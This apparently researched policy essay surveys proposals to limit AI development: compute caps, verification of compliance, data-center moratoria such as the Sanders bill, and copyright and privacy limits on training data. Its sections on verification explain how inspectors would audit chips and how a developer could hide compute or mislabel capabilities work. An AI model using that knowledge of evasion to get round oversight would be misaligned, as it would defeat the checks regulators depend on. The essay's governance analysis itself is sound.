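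Countries would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented computers. Each government would file a register of its clusters, listing locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. New chips would be recorded at the factory, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

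Better training methods would gradually weaken a fixed cap, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered clusters, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The agency would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Signatories could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scientists could still study uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general.

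The treaty's restrictions on AI research are the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But interviews would reveal less about research done by AI agents, which is a growing share of the work. In the United States, the restrictions could also conflict with the right to free speech. The closest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Whether that law is constitutional is still unresolved, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* that could have tested it.

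An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and act only by consensus. A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice to a declared or undeclared site. The council would have to agree, so either power could block an inspection of itself. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The MIRI version relies more heavily on whistleblowers, to whom signatories would offer asylum, and on each country's own spies.

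The draft treaty's first responses to a violation are sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it permits sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, even against countries that haven't joined. An attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger had passed. But the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so a government that refused to stop training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could, in principle, face an attack.

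The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a field of AI safety research with years of proven success and broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. The treaty leaves existing chatbots running, but its low limit and demanding conditions put it close to the absolute version of a Butlerian proposal.

### Aguirre's two caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, would set the limit much higher. He first presented his plan in a 2023 paper, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, and expanded it in 2025 into the book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*. In Chapter 8, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. He mainly wants to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, and he wants it defined as precisely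 as possible. General systems that already exist involve many gray areas, so he would leave them to regulators and courts.

Computing power can be capped at a precise number, and Aguirre's plan has two such caps. In his example, no training run could exceed 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. No publicly known training run had reached 10^27 FLOP when he published the essay, so the training cap would have stopped further growth without outlawing any known model.

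The limit on speed addresses a gap in any cap on training alone. Once a model exists, its owner can make it more productive by running it on more chips, so that it reasons for longer or works as thousands of copies at once. The speed limit equals the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Within that limit, a model with 100 billion parameters could produce 500 million tokens per second, far more than one person could use but perhaps not more than a large team of AI agents could. Lawmakers would have to decide when many copies count as one system, because a popular chatbot may use as many chips as such a team but for millions of unrelated conversations.

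Aguirre sketches a sequence for introducing the caps. The US government would ask companies to halt any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP and press other countries to do the same. Developers would register runs above 10^25. Clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP per second, about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. An international agreement would then extend the system to other countries.

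Liability would cover dangerous systems below the caps. Aguirre is most worried about AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Its developers and operators would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by building something narrow, weak or passive, by staying well below the compute caps, or by proving that the system was safe and controllable.

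A company could therefore build a very capable drug-design program without taking on the extra liability. The rule would discourage it from building a general agent that worked unsupervised, unless it was confident the agent was safe. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company can pay more than it owns. Liability gives developers little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost many times what they are worth, so the caps would have to guard against the worst cases.

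### A cap on the share of compute

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities R&D, rather than setting a fixed number of FLOP (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Capabilities R&D means research and training intended to make AI models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by one year. They regard the cap as a stopgap and would use the year to put a more durable policy, such as Plan S, in place.

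Each company would begin by logging every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, the code and data, and any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later trained on the exchange. Because companies own many kinds of chips, they would convert the hours of chip use into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.

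Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. In the illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19 percent for serving customers. Another 2 percent goes to customer requests that it later trains on, which counts toward the capabilities total. The rest is used for misuse monitoring and other research, or sits idle. In a second illustration, the company cuts the capabilities total to 20 percent and raises the share for customers to 51 percent. It still uses all of its data centers, and customers get more computing power.

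The company would publish the figures, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The reports would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, so outsiders could judge whether it had classified them honestly. In the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen recommend publishing at first through the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later through financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring heavier penalties.

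The effect of the cap depends heavily on what counts as capabilities R&D. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could improve both its safety and usefulness. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because companies would gain nothing by moving compute to safety research or to the public. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. That protects the cap, but some real safety research would have to compete with capabilities work for the same 15 percent.

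A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more capabilities research as the company grows. Cutting that research from 66 percent of compute to 15 percent would reduce it by more than three-quarters, but a company that then acquired 4.4 times as many chips could legally do as much of it as before. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the percentage over time or limit the number of chips as well.

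A deployment lag instead limits which models a company may use for AI research. With a six-month lag, a company could sell its newest model to customers but would have to use models at least six months old for its own AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed such a lag. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag matters more once AI does most of the research.

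Both approaches slow the discovery of better methods, unlike a limit on training runs alone. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that if companies only postpone their large runs, they keep finding improvements that they have not yet used. The next permitted run could then produce a sudden jump in ability, and other countries could steal the improvements in the meantime. The MIRI draft addresses the same problem by banning research into better methods.

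### The thresholds already in law

Existing laws use compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, but the Act does not ban any model because of the compute used to train it.

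In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

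The table compares these lines with the proposed caps and shows how long two clusters of H100s would take to reach each one at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

| Training compute | Consequence of exceeding it | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Permission and monitoring (MIRI draft) | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training (MIRI draft) | 6 months | 42 minutes |
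| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training (MIRI draft) | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Testing and reporting duties (EU law) | 50 years | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Publication and reporting duties (California law) | 500 years | 4 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban on training (Aguirre's example) | 5,000 years | 9 to 10 months |

A company with a large data center could exceed the MIRI limit in less than a day, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent to stop it. The same data center would take months to exceed Aguirre's limit, which would give inspectors time to notice, though companies now build larger data centers that could exceed it sooner.

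### How inspectors would check

A developer can comply with a threshold by estimating its own compute and filling in a form. A cap needs stronger proof of compliance, especially between rival countries, because a government that cannot tell whether others are cheating has a reason to cheat first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether countries can verify it. The UN's scientific advisers say in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that countries could verify amounts of compute now or in the near future.

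Lifland divides auditing into two tasks. Auditors must check that the company's known chips are doing what it claims, and that it has no others. Neither check is much use without the other, since even a perfect record of every declared chip would not reveal a secret data center.

The search for hidden chips would start with the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register almost every new chip and track it to its data center. China's growing chip industry would need its own inspectors.

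Chips already in use are harder to trace. Governments could search sales records, question the technicians who build data centers, and look for unusual power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Inspectors are therefore least likely to find the smallest clusters that the treaty would require owners to declare.

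At a declared data center, a power meter shows how hard the chips are working, which limits how much computation the owner can hide, but it does not directly show what the chips are computing. Network traffic is a better clue, because thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange corrections to its parameters over very fast connections. Inference needs much less communication, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough to answer customers but too slow to train a large model. This method may become less effective as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because much of that training is itself inference.

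Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. A company would declare each job and save its code, data and intermediate results. The inspectors would pick segments at random, run them again on trusted chips, and compare the answers. If the company had lied about a fraction f of its segments, and the inspectors repeated n of them, their chance of catching at least one lie would be

1 − (1 − f)^n.

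If 5 percent of the segments are false and inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a company might hide cheating within that tolerance. Random checks also would not reveal chips that the company never declared.

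A more ambitious approach is to build the limits into the chips. Aguirre notes that the hardware in many phones already checks an operating system's cryptographic signature and blocks installation if the system isn't approved. An AI chip with similar checks could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set number of operations until a regulator sent a new license.

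A chip could prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer would send it a random number, and the chip would send the number back signed with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of less than four milliseconds would show that the chip was within 600 kilometers of the computer. The proof would fail if someone had copied the key from the chip.

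Most of these tools are not ready for use between hostile governments. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a determined state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Owners would then have to replace or refit their old chips, which might take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centers, or the chips would have to be switched off. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on how distrustful parties could check each other's chips, invites critics to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

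Verification of a percentage cap is at a similar stage, although the companies involved may be more willing to cooperate. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. Such a company might use chips outside the audit or describe capabilities work as something else, possibly without its leaders' knowledge. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If this means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent. Nobody has yet tested the figure in an audit of a large AI company.

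Inference, or running trained models, may prove to be the most serious gap. The MIRI draft mainly controls training, on the assumption that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but warned that if it changed, governments would have to control how people run models as well. By November 2026, Larsen and Dean were designing logs to track the AI agents that carry out research inside companies. An inspector now has to distinguish an agent improving an AI model from one fixing a customer's website, and power meter readings can be the same for both.

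### The cost to privacy

To make that distinction, auditors need to know what people use AI for. Under the share cap, company logs would include transcripts of conversations, unless the company has agreed with a customer not to keep them. Those exceptions protect privacy but leave auditors less to examine. AI companies already hold much of this information, so the new privacy risk comes mainly from collecting it for inspection and showing it to more people.

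The MIRI draft goes further. Its inspectors could examine all the data for a monitored training run, which might include medical records, bank details or trade secrets. They would read it under supervision and could not take copies away. Researchers in restricted fields would have to accept interviews and checks on their employment, even if nobody suspected them of anything. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would have to let the agency verify what their large computers were doing, though the draft offers less intrusive methods for sensitive sites.

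Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a few people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon, but the surveillance would begin when the treaty took effect.

Better technology could reduce the intrusion. An on-chip meter could report the number of operations without revealing what the user typed, and an automated check could show inspectors only whether a job had passed. The working paper on distrustful parties lists AI users' privacy first among the properties its system should have. But if a chip needs regular permission to run, whoever grants that permission can also switch it off. In Aguirre's design, a regulator would have that power and could use it to stop a dangerous training run or to shut down a political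 opponent's computers.

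## Could stopping data centers do the same job?

Governments could also restrict compute by refusing permission for data centers or for the electricity that runs them. This would avoid most of the surveillance that a compute cap requires, since officials would not need to know what anyone was computing. Towns, counties and one state have already halted new data centers, mostly over issues such as electricity bills and water. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national halt meant to slow AI itself.

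### Electricity as a measure of compute

The industry measures a data center by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The power supply puts a rough ceiling on computation:

compute ≈ power × time × operations per joule

A joule is one watt for one second. An H100 draws about 1,400 watts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. At a working speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it does roughly 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A 50 MW site full of H100s could pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days, California's 10^26 in eleven weeks, and the 10^27 in Aguirre's example in about two years. A 1 GW site could reach 10^27 in less than six weeks.

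Sites of that size are new. According to Kirsten Stade in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), the largest data center of 2010 could draw 0.1 GW. Some can now draw 2 GW, enough for 1.6 million homes, and Nvidia has announced plans for a site a hundred times the size of the 2010 one.

Total capacity is growing as well. In 2024, 1,230 data centers in the top US locations used 10.7 GW of power, according to *Legislative Model for Data Centers 2026* (2026), a model law published by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Stargate, a single building program led by OpenAI, has a planned capacity of 10 GW. Europe's capacity is expected to more than double in the coming years, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026).

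### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers a site of any size if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 MW and has equipment typical of AI, meaning either racks that can each receive at least 20 kW or cooling that brings liquid to the components. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid coverage by dividing a campus into 19 MW pieces.

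From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading" of such a site. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could keep using them to train and sell models.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws with these effects:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
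- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that spread the companies' wealth.
- New or upgraded data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the approval of the communities they affect.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Read literally, the conditions are very hard to meet, because no policy can guarantee that AI won't displace anyone. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them, as it can any statute, so the list mainly shows what the sponsors want in exchange. The bill is a moderate Butlerian proposal in that all existing AI would stay lawful, but its conditions for ending the moratorium are as demanding as those in some absolute versions.

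The sponsors also tried to stop companies from building elsewhere. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would at first cover American allies as well as rivals. But a country could qualify for exports by adopting the safeguards without a moratorium. If France passed comparable laws before the United States did, it could buy American chips and build data centers while construction in the United States was still frozen.

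The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's electricity, water, emissions, noise and jobs. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. It also does not define "upgrading" or "at scale", two of its most important terms, so officials and courts would have to interpret them.

On the day the bill was announced, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). It was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders has since announced a separate bill aimed at superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence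 Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes that bill as going too far.

### Limits on energy and water

The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), which campaigns against unlimited economic growth, proposes a Limits to AI Act that would go beyond a moratorium. In CASSE's introduction to the act, Stade writes that it "puts meaningful bounds" on AI's threats to people and nature. She includes the danger that AI will escape human control, but gives equal weight to the harm AI already does through its demand for energy and water and through the air pollution and noise from generating its power.

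How much such a law would restrict AI depends on which quantity it caps. A cap on the power a site may draw limits how many chips can run at once. A cap on its energy use over a year is looser, because a company could leave chips idle for months and then run them all for one large training job. A cap on water might not restrict AI at all. Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water, and an owner who switched to sealed pipes and fans could run just as many chips, though often with a higher electricity bill.

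Efficiency rules can even increase the amount of computing a data center does. Suppose a data center is allowed to draw 50 MW and uses a third of it for cooling and other overhead, leaving about 33 MW for the chips. If the owner cuts the overhead to a tenth, the chips get 45 MW and can do about a third more work within the same limit. The Irish Times reports that the European Commission plans minimum performance standards for new and existing data centers. These standards could save a good deal of electricity without slowing AI.

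The complaint about electricity bills also has a remedy that doesn't restrict AI. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers, who can be left paying if the data center later closes. The *Legislative Model for Data Centers 2026* would make large users pay the full cost of their electricity and water. In September 2026 the House passed a bill with a similar aim, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, 2026). It would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the power they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

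Such a rule makes AI somewhat more expensive, but companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers can probably afford it. It may also remove the main local objection to a new site. In November, opponents of another bipartisan bill, which would make AI companies pay their grid costs, said they feared it would speed up the boom (Lavelle, 2026, *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*). People who want less AI and people who want lower electricity bills can campaign together against a data center, but they will disagree once the developer offers to pay.

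### State and local moratoria

In April 2026 Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide halt, an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 MW while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The state did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council.

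New York succeeded on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halted new projects needing more than 50 MW while officials studied the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. The legislature had passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were then seeking grid connections in the state. That is more power than all 1,230 sites in the Wisconsin figures used in 2024, though developers often apply for power they never use.

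The order lasts a year, and AI advocates feared it would encourage Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Some New York lawmakers think it is too weak. By early December, a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul's desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Most moratoria are local. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026, and lawmakers supporting the Sanders bill had already counted more than 100 American communities with moratoria, according to the trade site Baxtel. By that month, lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found almost 400 new data center bills of all kinds in twelve months. The share that offered incentives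 to developers had fallen from 32 percent to 11 percent.

### Effects on AI

These state and local measures all leave existing chips running. A company that cannot build new data centers can still train larger models by using computing capacity that now serves its customers. Larsen and Dean's cap would force the opposite shift, from training to serving customers.

Owners could also replace old chips with better ones. If a new chip does twice as many operations per joule, refitting an existing site doubles its compute without a new building or more power. A moratorium on new sites would not prevent this. The Sanders bill probably would, because it counts server racks as part of the data center and forbids upgrades. But the Energy Department would have to decide whether an owner who replaces a broken chip with a faster one has upgraded the site. To find out, it would have to inspect the equipment,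 which would take the same inspectors as a compute cap.

An even greater weakness of state and local limits is that builders can go elsewhere. A chatbot user in Albany cannot tell whether the answer came from a data center in New York or Ohio, and a training run can take place almost anywhere with power and a good network connection. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes builders "hopping across town, county, or state borders" in search of weaker rules. New York's order will therefore do much more to protect the state's grid than to slow AI, unless enough other places adopt similar limits to make suitable sites scarce.

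A national halt would not stop data centers in other countries. The European Union wants more of them, according to a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). The export ban in the Sanders bill would close much of this gap, since Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. The ban would be harder to apply to chips shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a third country, although the United States already claims authority over many foreign-made chips under its export rules. Even with the ban, China would keep building data centers with its own chips.

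The cost to the United States would be large. City Journal, a conservative magazine, attacked the bill as a halt to "America's AI economy". It put the industry's spending on data centers this year at more than $750 billion, mostly within the country, and pointed out that taxes on data centers cover almost the entire operating budget of Loudoun County, Virginia. The spending figure is also a rough measure of how much AI growth a national halt could prevent, so it supports the sponsors' view that the bill would have a real effect.

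A halt can also cover computing that has nothing to do with AI. A limit based only on megawatts applies equally to a bank's servers and a chatbot's. The sites in the Wisconsin figures averaged less than 9 MW, so most fell below Maine's 20 MW line, but a new data center for storage or online shopping might exceed it. Sanders's additional tests for dense racks and liquid cooling exempt many such sites. They would still cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer, because it needs the same concentrated power and cooling.

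Even so, data centers have practical advantages as a target. A gigawatt site can cover hundreds of acres, needs its own power lines and takes years to plan and build, so officials learn about it long before it opens. State and local governments already control permits, land use, water and tax incentives, so they can act without a treaty or a new kind of chip.

Some local governments cannot ban data centers outright, though the AI Now Institute suggests that they can reject applications that conflict with their plans for water, energy or heat. Public infrastructure on federal land is also generally exempt from local zoning, according to the institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. A federal government that wants more data centers can therefore offer developers sites where a county may be unable to block construction.

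A planning board also decides on a building, while people who object to AI mostly object to what companies do with it. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking construction "a tempting shortcut" and argues that the real challenge is democratic oversight of how AI develops. The Sanders bill tries to use limits on construction as a bargaining tool, giving companies that want to build a reason to accept federal oversight. A county has much less to bargain with. It can demand quieter fans or a new substation, but it has no authority to approve the model the company will train.

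## How would a limit on training data work?

A training run needs text as well as chips and electricity, and much of that text belongs to people who never agreed to its use. Yet few proposals would set a legal maximum on the amount of data. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would require developers to report their training data to inspectors but would cap only the compute. Most existing restrictions come from laws that protect authors, privacy or competition. These laws restrict the sources of data rather than the amount, so a company that finds a lawful source can usually continue training.

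### Copyright

European Union law lets developers copy works for training unless the owner objects. Article 4 of a 2019 directive allows "text and data mining", the automated analysis of text to find patterns, on any work the developer can lawfully access. This exception depends on the owner's right to opt out (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026), and for material on the web, the opt-out has to be in a form that software can read. Most web content carries no such opt-out, according to the law firm REVERA's commentary *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, so companies may train on it by default.

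The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers language models. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the court, concluded in a non-binding opinion that it generally does. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had brought the case against Google. His opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), is stricter about chatbots that fetch a news article and reuse it in an answer. In his view, infringement then depends on whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, and on whether its answer repeats the article's wording closely enough to replace the original. A judgment along these lines might make Google pay for news, but it would not restrict the training of Google's models.

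The Good Lobby, a European campaign group, notes that a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models infringe copyright. The case, decided in November 2025, concerned song lyrics that the models had memorized and could repeat. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate texts before training, so they could comply with such a ruling and still build a model of the same size.

American law has no opt-out for copyright holders. A company that copies protected work without permission can argue that the copying is fair use. According to Ohio State University Libraries, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original mattered most in the early AI cases. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August.

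The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, which three authors sued in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per willfully infringed work, so the company could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 (ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete any model.

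By then Anthropic had also found a lawful source. Gyges recounts in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy* that it bought and scanned about two million printed books. The settlement cost about $3,000 per book, or roughly three cents per token, since a book of ordinary length comes to about 100,000 tokens. At that price, ten trillion tokens would cost $300 billion, which would stop almost any developer. But the $3,000 is a penalty for piracy, and a secondhand copy of the same book may cost $10. Copyright would severely limit training data only if courts or legislators made companies pay a high price for the training itself.

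Some judges might restrict training on copyrighted books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* said that training on books without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Meta still won, which the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that has defended OpenAI in copyright suits, nevertheless saw a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. A transformative use puts the work to a new purpose, which favors fair use.

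Copyright has helped to close at least one AI company. Ross Intelligence, which made a search tool for lawyers, shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of a suit by Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw. In September 2026 Ross lost the first American appeal about AI training. Its contractors had written about 25,000 training memos with questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The court found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a direct competitor, although it could have written its questions from ten million free judgments. The judges wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

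Ross had used less than a tenth of a percent of Westlaw's headnotes. It therefore lost over using a few thousand sentences to build a small, specialized tool, while Anthropic won on using millions of books to train a general model. Anyone who wants to restrain the most powerful AI would want nearly the opposite. The judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, though lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The outcome for chatbots is still open. In October, a California judge hearing a suit over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*), although she had seemed receptive to them at an earlier hearing.

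Copyright is also an odd basis for holding AI back. The US Constitution allows it in order to promote the progress of "Science and useful Arts", and Gwern's essay *Copyright & AI* argues that this purpose should decide whether copyright restricts training. People who posted their writing online before anyone expected chatbots had enough reason to write it, so the training cannot have discouraged them. Gwern makes an exception for chatbots that summarize today's newspaper, since they could take away the income that pays for reporting. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) makes a similar distinction and warns that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's consequences. An author who wins a copyright case is usually content with a license fee, and a company that pays it may train any model it likes.

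### Privacy law and deletion orders

Privacy law comes closer to limiting the quantity of data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the personal data an organization processes must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Regulators enforce this rule, known as data minimization, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

Data minimization is hard to apply to general-purpose models because it allows whatever data is "necessary" for a company's purpose. A company delivering a parcel needs an address but not a date of birth, whereas a company building a general-purpose model can argue that it needs everything, because such a model improves with almost any additional text. France's regulator has said that minimization does not rule out very large training sets, as long as developers select and clean the data. The rule also covers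 only personal data, so it does not apply to most of a chemistry textbook.

European regulators have delayed AI companies and permanently kept some data out of training. Italy's authority suspended ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and a way to object. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta began about a year later with an opt-out form. The social network X agreed never to train its chatbot Grok on European posts it had collected over about three months of 2024. None of these actions kept a company from building its next model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make training on personal data easier by stating in the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest.

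Amnesty International would make privacy law much stricter. In *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), it calls on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built through unlawful web scraping (the automated copying of websites). Its briefing *Unlawful by design* argues that such systems rely on mass invasions of privacy and are incompatible with human rights law. Since nearly every leading chatbot was trained on scraped text, the ban could outlaw most of today's models. But a company could still build an equally powerful model from lawfully obtained data. The Taggart Tech blogger shares many of Amnesty's concerns and refuses to use the technology, but *GenAI* (2026) opposes a government ban because people will build and use language models regardless.

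A regulator that finds a model unlawful can sometimes order its deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. A year later the commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children. EU data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they too could order a company to erase a model.

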